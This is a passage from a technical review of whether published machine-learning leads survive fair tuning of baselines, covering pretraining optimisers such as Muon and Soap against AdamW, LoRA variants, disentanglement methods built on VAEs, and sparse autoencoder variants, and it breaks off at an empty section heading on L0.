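Most developers of large language models train them with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with a different form of weight decay. Creators of rival optimisers have typically claimed that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, revised October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues found that much of this claimed speedup came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed speedups.

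Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They tuned one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a grid and keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to those twelve cases.

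They measured speed in data. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens D:

L(D) = aD⁻ᵇ + c

To calculate the speedup of another optimiser that reached some loss with D tokens, they solved this equation for the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss and divided that number by D. A speedup of 1.3 therefore means that AdamW needs 30% more tokens. The speedup doesn't account for the extra computation that some optimisers require at each step, which earlier work had reduced to under 10%.

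When AdamW was tuned equally carefully, no rival optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best were matrix-based optimisers such as Muon, Soap and Kron, which multiply a layer's gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, while optimisers that rescale each weight separately averaged under 1.2 times. Soap's creators had tuned their baseline separately, and the speedup they claimed, 1.4, was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

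At 1.2 billion parameters, the lead of Muon and Soap over AdamW shrank to a factor of about 1.1, no better than that of NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. Muon also did no better than AdamW on ten benchmark tasks, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%. Curves fitted to these runs predict that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data. Part of this decline may come from the method, because Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings against a full search only for AdamW, and Muon's could have been further from its optimum.

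Shared settings would have distorted this comparison badly. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. In one test, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over Mars, a rival that is not matrix-based. Tuning the baseline is not always enough. The Sophia paper reported a twofold speedup even after AdamW's learning rate had been tuned, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

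### Why two careful benchmarks disagree

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours, and found that habitual settings can decide a ranking. Soap beat AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model with the weight decay, final learning rate and extra loss term common in popular code, but lost to it with the settings they found worked better.

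In their benchmarks, Semenov and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall to a small value by the end of training, but they ranked the optimisers differently. At 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues found AdEMAMix and Mars, which both extend AdamW without using matrices, clearly ahead of the rest, including Muon. Wen and colleagues found Muon and the other matrix-based optimisers ahead of Mars, and did not test AdEMAMix.

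Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size, the amount of text processed before each change to the weights, explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches should favour AdEMAMix and Mars, because gradients from small batches are noisier and both methods reduce noise by averaging. This fits the results for AdEMAMix, which led at every batch size but might have led by less with larger ones. But Semenov and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Mars, which did poorly with the smallest batches and rose to second place at 262,000 tokens.

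Learning rates explain the difference better than batch size does for the larger models. At 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens, so batch size can no longer account for it. They used learning rates between 0.001 and 0.002, which they had carried over from smaller models and, for some optimisers, did not retune. Wen and colleagues searched more widely at 520 million parameters and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. They also tuned a separate learning rate for the part of the model that Muon does not handle. Semenov and colleagues' own results support this explanation. When they swept the learning rate on a small model, Soap and a version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have been better still.

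Each ranking describes a particular range of batch sizes and learning rates, so neither is simply wrong. Running the disputed optimisers at both groups' batch sizes, with the wider range of learning rates, would show how much of the disagreement remains. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives some outside support for AdEMAMix's lead over AdamW. It reports that AdEMAMix beat AdamW but lost to a new optimiser, ADANA. The researchers set AdEMAMix's hyperparameters to mirror ADANA's instead of searching over them, so its win over AdamW is more convincing than its loss to ADANA.

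### Variants of LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained language model to a new task with relatively little compute. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two small matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + (α/r)AB, where the rank r is the inner dimension of A and B, and α is a scaling factor. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants and often reported large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned the learning rate and batch size and also compared ranks.

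In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. In the main test, they adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 10⁻⁶, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. At 10⁻⁴, plain LoRA reached 75.51%, and the best result from any variant was 75.59%. That lead of 0.08 percentage points is one of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and because they used a single seed, a difference of that size is meaningless.

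LoRA-GA has an advantage over plain LoRA at low learning rates because its starting values make the initial gradients about 100 times larger. Plain LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which makes the early gradients so small that the model barely changes when the learning rate is low. Settings that give plain LoRA too little training therefore favour LoRA-GA. Raising the batch size to 256, which means fewer steps, cut plain LoRA's score from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA held up. Other shared settings hurt LoRA-GA instead. For example, dropout lowered its score from 72.02% to 51.33% but made little difference to most variants.

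Lee and colleagues compared fewer variants but tuned more settings and ran each configuration three times. Their results for PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest components of W, show how a ranking can depend on a shared learning rate. These are average accuracies on mathematics problems for a small model, Gemma-3-1B:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12% | 13.67% | 4.55 |
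| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54% | 20.68% (its best) | 3.14 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.46% (its best) | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |

A researcher could report a lead of more than 4 points for either method by choosing the learning rate. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs and about 5% of the untuned gap at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

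Lee and colleagues also explain why the best learning rates differ. In theory, the best rate is inversely related to the sharpest curvature of the loss, because a large step overshoots where the loss bends steeply. In another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, they measured about ten times as much curvature at PiSSA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. A shared learning rate is therefore unfair for this kind of variant, and researchers can measure the cause before training.

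When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate of all nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, the best and worst methods were only 0.84 points apart. Some small differences depended on the rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below and led by 0.33 at rank 256. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of weight changes separately, led by 1.1 points at rank 8. Three runs per configuration are too few to confirm the smaller of these gaps. LoRA-One, which they did not test, may be an exception. The LoRA-One paper still reports a gain of about 2% over plain LoRA after a search over many learning rates.

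### A small lead that grows with size

Xin tested how tuning affects the benefit of scaled weight decay in Muon. Standard decay has constant strength, while scaled decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same setting, scaled decay lowered prediction error by 0.035 bits per byte of text, an improvement that would otherwise take 1.52 times as much computation. After joint tuning of the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), equivalent to only 1.03 times as much computation. Scaled decay had lower error with all four seeds.

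Xin then repeated the comparison with larger models. To save computation, Xin tuned only the weight decay in these runs and left the learning rate at a predicted value. The smallest model has a survival of 10% when tuned this way, compared with 7% in the fuller search, and the 10% figure is the one to compare with the larger models.

| Active parameters | Untuned gap | Tuned gap | Survival | Seeds | Best setting outside the range tried |
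|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% | 4 | neither version |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% | 1 | scaled decay |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% | 1 | both versions |

The method improved less with model size than the doubling of survival suggests. The tuned gap grew by a factor of 1.43, while the untuned gap shrank by a factor of 1.45. About half of the rise in survival therefore occurred because the shared setting became less unsuitable for constant decay as the models grew. Survival measures how misleading the shared setting was, so the tuned gap is the better measure of the method.

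Even the growth of the tuned gap is uncertain, because it rests on three model sizes and only the smallest has more than one seed. At the largest size, the estimated best settings for both versions lay outside the range Xin had tried, so a wider search could change the gap. Using settings predicted from the smaller models made the result there up to 0.002 bits per byte worse, a large fraction of the tuned gap. The models are also tiny. The largest has 15 million active parameters (94 million in total), compared with 130 million in the smallest models that Wen and colleagues trained. Scaled decay's growing lead in this range does not conflict with Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW at much larger sizes, because the two studies compared different things.

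### How much of a lead remains

Survival can be worked out, at least roughly, for several of these comparisons:

| Comparison | Lead before tuning | Lead after tuning | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHN over LSTM, perplexity points (Melis and colleagues) | 3.6 | −3.9 | −108% |
| PiSSA over LoRA, accuracy points (Lee and colleagues) | 4.55 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Scaled over constant weight decay, bits per byte (Xin) | 0.0350 | 0.0026 | 7% |
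| Muon over AdamW, extra text AdamW needs (Wen and colleagues) | 100% | 30% in small models, 10% at 1.2 billion parameters | 30%, then 10% |

A negative survival means that the ranking reversed. For the RHN and Muon, the lead before tuning comes from earlier papers with different set-ups, so other changes may account for part of the drop in the lead. For PiSSA and scaled weight decay, the researchers measured the lead before and after tuning in a single set-up. Survival for PiSSA depends on which learning rate is treated as the shared one.

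When the baselines are tuned, a method's published lead usually shrinks, sometimes reverses and occasionally holds under particular conditions. Adam stayed well ahead of momentum on a transformer but not on a small image classifier. Matrix-based optimisers kept a lead of about 1.3x in small models and 1.1x in larger ones. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty won on images of faces but lost on images of digits.

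The size of a published lead was a poor predictor of whether it would last. A twofold speedup and an 11-point gain in accuracy both depended heavily on one learning rate. Soap's result suggests that whether the original researchers had tuned the baseline was a better predictor, although Sophia's result shows that tuning the baseline does not guarantee a lasting lead.

Researchers tend to rerun rankings they already doubt, so these cases are not a random sample. The share of leads that disappeared here is probably higher than it would be across machine learning as a whole.

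## Do disentanglement scores depend more on tuning than on the method?

A 2019 comparison of methods for learning disentangled representations is a close counterpart, in interpretability research, to the reruns of accuracy rankings. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input. It is disentangled if each number, or coordinate, tracks one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's colour, size or position. Researchers have long described such representations as more interpretable than ordinary ones because a person could read or adjust one property at a time.

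### The variational autoencoder

Most of the methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short list of coordinates z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample of z. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, maximises this quantity, averaged over the training images:

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior p(z) whose coordinates are independent. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A higher β limits how much information the coordinates can carry, which is supposed to push the model towards giving each factor its own coordinate. β is therefore a regularisation strength, much like λ in a sparse autoencoder.

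Other variants change the penalty. AnnealedVAE gradually loosens the limit on information during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among the coordinates but estimate it in different ways. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between coordinates. Each method has its own regularisation strength, on its own scale.

### Six methods under equal conditions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues compared these six methods on seven image datasets in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). They fixed six regularisation strengths for each method in advance and trained every combination of method, strength and dataset from 50 seeds, which makes 6 × 6 × 7 × 50 = 12,600 models. All models had ten coordinates and the same architecture, optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

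They scored every model with six disentanglement metrics, all of which need the true factor values as labels. For example, the Mutual Information Gap (MIG) measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about a factor than the second most informative one. It divides this gap by the factor's entropy (its total information) and averages over factors. DCI Disentanglement trains a predictor of each factor and checks whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor. The FactorVAE score, named after the method it was published with, takes batches of images that share one factor's value and tests whether the coordinate that varies least in a batch identifies that factor.

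The ranges of scores overlapped heavily between methods, and no method was consistently better than the others. Locatello and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variance in scores each choice could explain. The method alone explained 37% on average. The method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed. Averaging their results over the six metrics gives these shares for each dataset:

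| Dataset | Method | Regularisation strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Average | 37% | 22% | 41% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

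Locatello and colleagues concluded that random seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the method. Together, seeds and hyperparameters explained 63% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method explained 37%. But regularisation strength alone explained less than the method on every dataset except Shapes3D, and the seed mattered more than tuning in this study. The share explained by tuning also depends on which values the researchers tried, and they varied only one hyperparameter per method.

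Individual results vary widely around the averages. For one metric, the method explained 1% of the variance on Cars3D and 89% on Scream-dSprites. A single poor method can produce a high share, and AnnealedVAE did poorly on Scream-dSprites, so the 89% does not establish which method is best.

Locatello and colleagues point out that some methods might have done better with a different set of six strengths. Duan, Matthey and colleagues found some evidence for this when they reanalysed many of the same trained models in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). By their own measure, no FactorVAE or DIP-VAE model did well on dSprites at any of the six strengths, which suggests that all six were poor choices for that dataset.

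The shared settings could also have hurt some methods. Locatello and colleagues used batches of 64 images throughout, while the original experiments used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. The β-TCVAE paper reported that small batches did little harm, but Locatello and colleagues also did not retune the learning rate for each method. The study therefore shows that no method wins reliably under these conditions, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equally good.

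Locatello and colleagues checked whether models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task, and found no reliable benefit. They did not test interpretability directly by checking whether people understood those models better.

### Choosing a run without labels

The random seed affects scores so much that a researcher who has picked a good method and regularisation strength still has to pick a good run. On Cars3D, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

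Locatello and colleagues argue against keeping the run with the highest disentanglement score. These methods are meant to work without labels, but the metrics need many labels. A researcher who has labels could use them in training, and should then compare the result with other methods that do so. Tuning on the score that the study reports would also bias the comparison, partly because the best of many noisy scores is inflated.

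They tested two ways of choosing without labels from the dataset at hand. One was to use quantities available from training, such as reconstruction error or the size of the penalty. These had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. The other was to find the best setting on a labelled dataset and transfer it to a new one. They compared the chosen setting, run from a new seed, with a randomly chosen model and counted ties as successes:

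| Where the chosen setting was tested | Did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, another metric | 62.6% |
| Another dataset, same metric | 59.3% |
| Another dataset, another metric | 54.9% |

Good settings therefore carried over to new seeds but only slightly to new datasets, where choosing at random would succeed about half the time.

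Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. There are infinitely many ways to mix any two or more independent factors so that every new coordinate depends on every original factor, yet the new coordinates have the same distribution and can generate the same data. A method that uses only the data cannot identify the true coordinates, so it needs further assumptions about the data and the model.

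The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the right answer. Duan and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work suggesting that VAEs, as researchers usually build them, have a helpful bias towards separating factors that change the image by different amounts.

### Agreement between runs

If that bias exists, runs that succeed should find the same coordinates, while runs that fail should mix the factors in different ways. Duan and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing runs without labels, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It works as follows:

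1. Train several seeds at each hyperparameter setting.
2. Compare each model with others trained at the same setting, measuring how strongly each coordinate of one model is related to each coordinate of the other.
3. Give a pair a high score if each informative coordinate matches just one in the other model, ignoring order and sign.
4. Score each model by the median over its pairs.

Across 3,600 models trained on two labelled datasets, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four labelled metrics, or 0.60 when UDR also compared models across settings. The labelled metrics' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

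UDR has weaknesses that matter for a comparison of methods. It cannot detect a single good run among failures, because that run has nothing to match. It also does not penalise a model for leaving factors out, and such models often score higher than those that capture every factor. Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence of disentanglement, because if every run mixed two factors in the same way, UDR would reward them all. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues call UDR a heuristic based on stability and still describe selection without labels as an open challenge. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also calls the problem open and proposes comparing how runs develop during training.

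### A few labels or other hints

A small number of labels makes the problem much easier. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that a few labels are enough to pick good runs, even if some of those labels are wrong, and that using them in training works even better. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), describes selection among 23,040 models with as few as 100 labelled images, about 0.01% of dSprites or 0.5% of Cars3D. The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because labels give direct information about the factors.

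Weak supervision provides hints instead of labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds that researchers have used to build models that can provably recover the factors, including pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors, data from several environments, and sequences over time. Each proof depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

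Labels and hints are also part of the tuning budget. If a researcher uses 100 labels to choose among one method's runs but chooses among another's at random, the first method has an advantage even if both methods get the same number of configurations.

A language model that can read images may be able to supply the labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, reports that replacing the true labels with such a model's judgements barely changed the ranking of methods. But ranking different methods may be easier than telling a good seed from a bad one.

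### Metrics that disagree

A better way of choosing runs would still need a trustworthy metric. Locatello and colleagues' longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds an eighth dataset and describes two models that look about equally disentangled to a person. The first model scores higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

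*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the metrics on representations built directly from known factors rather than learned by a network, so any wrong score was due to the metric. None of the metrics examined passed all four tests. One common metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with its best-matching coordinate and averages the correlations. In a test with half as many coordinates as examples, pure noise scored 0.83.

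DCI Disentanglement had a different fault, which is that a wider model can seem more disentangled when it is not. For a representation that mixed the factors together, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Another measure, R², was little affected by noise and extra coordinates. But it measures whether a linear formula can recover the factors, so it cannot distinguish separate factors from a reversible linear mixture of them.

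An average over factors can also hide a failure on one of them. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) compares a β-VAE with the paper's own method, FactoMap, on images that vary only in hue and size. The β-VAE's overall scores were close to FactoMap's or higher, but its best coordinate for hue captured less of the information about hue, 0.67 against 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best coordinate for size captured more of the information about size than FactoMap's, 0.87 against 0.78. The comparison was unequal because Gupta and colleagues built into FactoMap the fact that hue is circular.

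### Has any ranking become stable?

Recent comparisons have not produced a stable ranking of the older methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares eight methods over ten seeds. On Cars3D, FactorVAE scored 0.906 on the FactorVAE metric, and InfoGAN-CR, a method based on generative adversarial networks, scored 0.411. On MPI3D, a dataset of robotic arm images, the order reversed, with FactorVAE at 0.152 and InfoGAN-CR at 0.439. Their DCI scores on MPI3D were nearly equal, at 0.240 and 0.241.

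The method introduced in the same paper had the highest DCI on all three datasets, including 0.458 on MPI3D against 0.337 for the runner-up, and the highest FactorVAE score on two. With ten seeds, leads of this size are unlikely to be due to luck, but extra seeds cannot correct for unequal tuning. The method's creators ran this comparison themselves, so an independent rerun with matched tuning would be a stronger test.

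Rankings also depend on the scoring procedure. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), the β-VAE beat a variant called bfVAE on a football dataset by 0.197 to 0.132 under one evaluation procedure and lost by 0.404 to 0.455 under another.

The effect of the random seed has been replicated more consistently than any ranking of methods. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471 for the β-VAE on dSprites when only the seed changed. It found much less variation for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, so methods may differ in reliability even when their typical scores are similar.

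Search ranges also vary between studies. For the β-VAE, Locatello and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 16, while *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) tried values from 0.1 to 10. A result from one range may not hold in the other.

### From small images to language models

The percentages from the 2019 study do not transfer to language models. They come from small networks with ten coordinates, trained from scratch on simple images whose few factors varied independently. Interpretability researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands of features to an already trained language model whose true factors are unknown.

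The difficulty of learning factors without labels does carry over to SAEs, which also learn without labels and so depend on assumptions, chiefly that few features are active at once. Mueller and colleagues note that there is no proof that ordinary SAEs recover the true concepts. One variant has such a proof, under its own assumptions. It learns from the differences between pairs of inputs in which concepts change, which is a form of weak supervision.

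Mueller and colleagues applied disentanglement metrics to SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, so DCI Disentanglement was high. But each concept was spread over many features, and a simple classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance at detecting the concept.

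Even when disentanglement scores were high, changing one concept also changed others. Mueller and colleagues amplified the feature most correlated with each concept and divided the effect on that concept by the total effect on the others. A ratio of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. On Pythia-70M, with nearly uncorrelated concepts in the training data, the average ratio was 0.29 for a standard SAE and 0.84 for a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. The type of SAE made a large difference in this test, but for both types the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect.

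The faults that Joshi and colleagues found in the metrics are likely to be worse for language models. They advise against relying on MCC when the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. Staying within that limit for a language model layer with 4,096 coordinates would take more than 40,000 labelled examples, but researchers often have a few hundred. Joshi and colleagues also recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the real one. Mueller and colleagues did something similar by including an SAE with random weights as a baseline for judging how much of a score comes from training.

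## Do rankings of sparse autoencoders survive changes of sparsity and training settings?

Researchers have proposed many variants of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually with evidence that the new variant beats older ones. Such rankings can depend on L0, the average number of features active per token, which is lower for sparser SAEs. They can also depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which researchers have varied much less than L0.

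### How each variant controls sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the SAE loss in a form that covers most variants:

‖x − x̂‖² + λₛLₛ + λₚLₚ

The first term is the reconstruction error, Lₛ is the sparsity penalty, and Lₚ is a term that revives features that never fire. The researcher sets the weights λₛ and λₚ. Some variants drop the sparsity penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

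| Variant | How it limits active features | Main sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | Penalises the sum of the feature values | Penalty weight |
| Gated | Decides which features are active separately from how strong they are, and penalises the first step | Penalty weight |
| JumpReLU | Sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training | Penalty weight or target L0 |
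| TopK | Keeps the k largest feature values for each token | k |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the b × k largest values in a batch of b tokens, so some tokens get more than k | k |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of features must reconstruct the activation alone; usually combined with BatchTopK | k and the group sizes |

A researcher can choose L0 directly for a TopK SAE, but has to search for a penalty weight that gives a similar L0 in a standard or gated SAE. Karvonen and colleagues note that their penalty-based SAEs may miss the intended L0, so comparisons at the same sparsity are often approximate.

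### Why one sparsity level is not enough

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B. SAEs with 128 active features tended to have lower automated interpretability scores than SAEs with 32. Comparing one variant at 32 features with another at 128 would therefore tend to favour the sparser one, regardless of which design is better.

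Balagansky and colleagues also proposed a new variant, HierarchicalTopK, which averages the reconstruction error over every number of active features from 1 to K:

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j most active features. With K set to 128, a single SAE of this kind scored almost the same with 128 active features as with 32. Its advantage over TopK should therefore look larger at 128 features than at 32, and a reader who saw only one of these comparisons could misjudge it.

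Some measures improve as L0 rises. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), sensitivity means how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles the text it usually fires on. A language model reads 15 examples that activate the feature and writes 10 similar ones, and the score is the share of these that activate it too. Sensitivity rose with L0 but fell as dictionaries grew. Together with Karvonen and colleagues' results, this gives the following pattern:

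| Measure | With more active features | With a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Usually worse | Better |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Feature absorption | Better | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Sensitivity | Better | Worse |

Tuning L0 or dictionary size for one of these measures can therefore worsen results on another. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each variant at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, which lets readers compare whole curves.

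### Where the benchmarks agree and disagree

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven variants, including p-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They scored the SAEs on eight measures.

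The rankings changed with L0. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most variants reconstructed about equally well, and only p-annealing and ReLU were clearly worse. Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures at L0 values between 40 and 200, but often lost its lead above 200. ReLU SAEs did poorly on most measures, but those with an L0 above 200 did best at sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can detect a known concept such as the sentiment of a review.

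The rankings also changed with the language model. One SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal, ablates features to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should be identifying profession. Matryoshka had a large lead on this test with Gemma-2-2B but not with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

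Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, scored SAEs without a language model as a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, then averaged each feature's activity over each story. One part of their score is the largest difference in any feature's average activity between the two stories in a pair. Another is the largest difference between any feature's activity and its average over all subjects. They compared 36 SAEs of six variants on Gemma-2-2B, all with about 65,000 features. TopK and p-annealing scored highest. They left out Matryoshka because it lacked the SAEBench scores needed for comparison.

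On a set of 48 SAEs, CE-Bench ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability score, compared with 50% expected by chance. But Gulko and colleagues had added a sparsity term to the CE-Bench score and chosen its weight to maximise this agreement. Without the term, agreement was 70%, which is the better estimate of how far the two methods agree independently.

The 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained cover five variants, three language models and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. The link they found between automated interpretability and usefulness for steering depended on L0. The table converts their rank correlations into the approximate share of pairs in which the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering:

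| L0 | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. The six correlations average 0.17, compared with 0.30 for all 90 SAEs together, so differences in sparsity may account for part of the overall correlation. The correlation also differed between SAE variants, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for gated SAEs.

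TopK does well in most of these comparisons. It ranked second in reconstruction at low L0, near the top on CE-Bench, and among the strongest in automated interpretability in Wang and colleagues' tests. Results vary more for the other variants. P-annealing was near the bottom for reconstruction in SAEBench but near the top on CE-Bench. ReLU was weak on most SAEBench measures and had consistently low sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' tests, but Wang and colleagues found its automated interpretability among the strongest at low L0. No variant leads on every measure, so anyone claiming that one SAE design is more interpretable has to specify the measure and the range of L0.

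### What the researchers tuned

Three of these studies trained their own SAEs and list their settings:

| Setting | Karvonen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Balagansky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Six targets, 20 to 640 | Six targets, 50 to 820 | 32, 64 and 128 for TopK and BatchTopK |
| Dictionary size | 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | 16,000 | 65,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
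| Training tokens | 500 million | About 500 million | 1 billion |

Each of the three studies lists a single learning rate for all variants, and none reports a learning-rate search for each variant. The researchers varied the penalty weights to reach different values of L0, not to find the weight with the best interpretability score. Their results are therefore fairly informative about sparsity, but they show the gap between variants only without learning-rate tuning. A shared learning rate can make one variant falsely appear better, as it did with variants of LoRA, and these studies don't show which variant it favoured.

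Karvonen et al. and Wang et al. also used the same batch size, warm-up periods and learning-rate decay schedule, so agreement between their rankings is no evidence that the rankings would hold if these settings changed. Agreement with CE-Bench is no evidence of this either, because Gulko et al. scored SAEs that others had already trained.

Training length is a less likely source of large false gaps. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 features at several points in training. On many measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, and scores kept improving slowly after that. Larger dictionaries may need longer training, but SAEBench trained every dictionary size on the same number of tokens, so some of the decline it found in larger dictionaries could come from too little training.

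### When L0 is wrong

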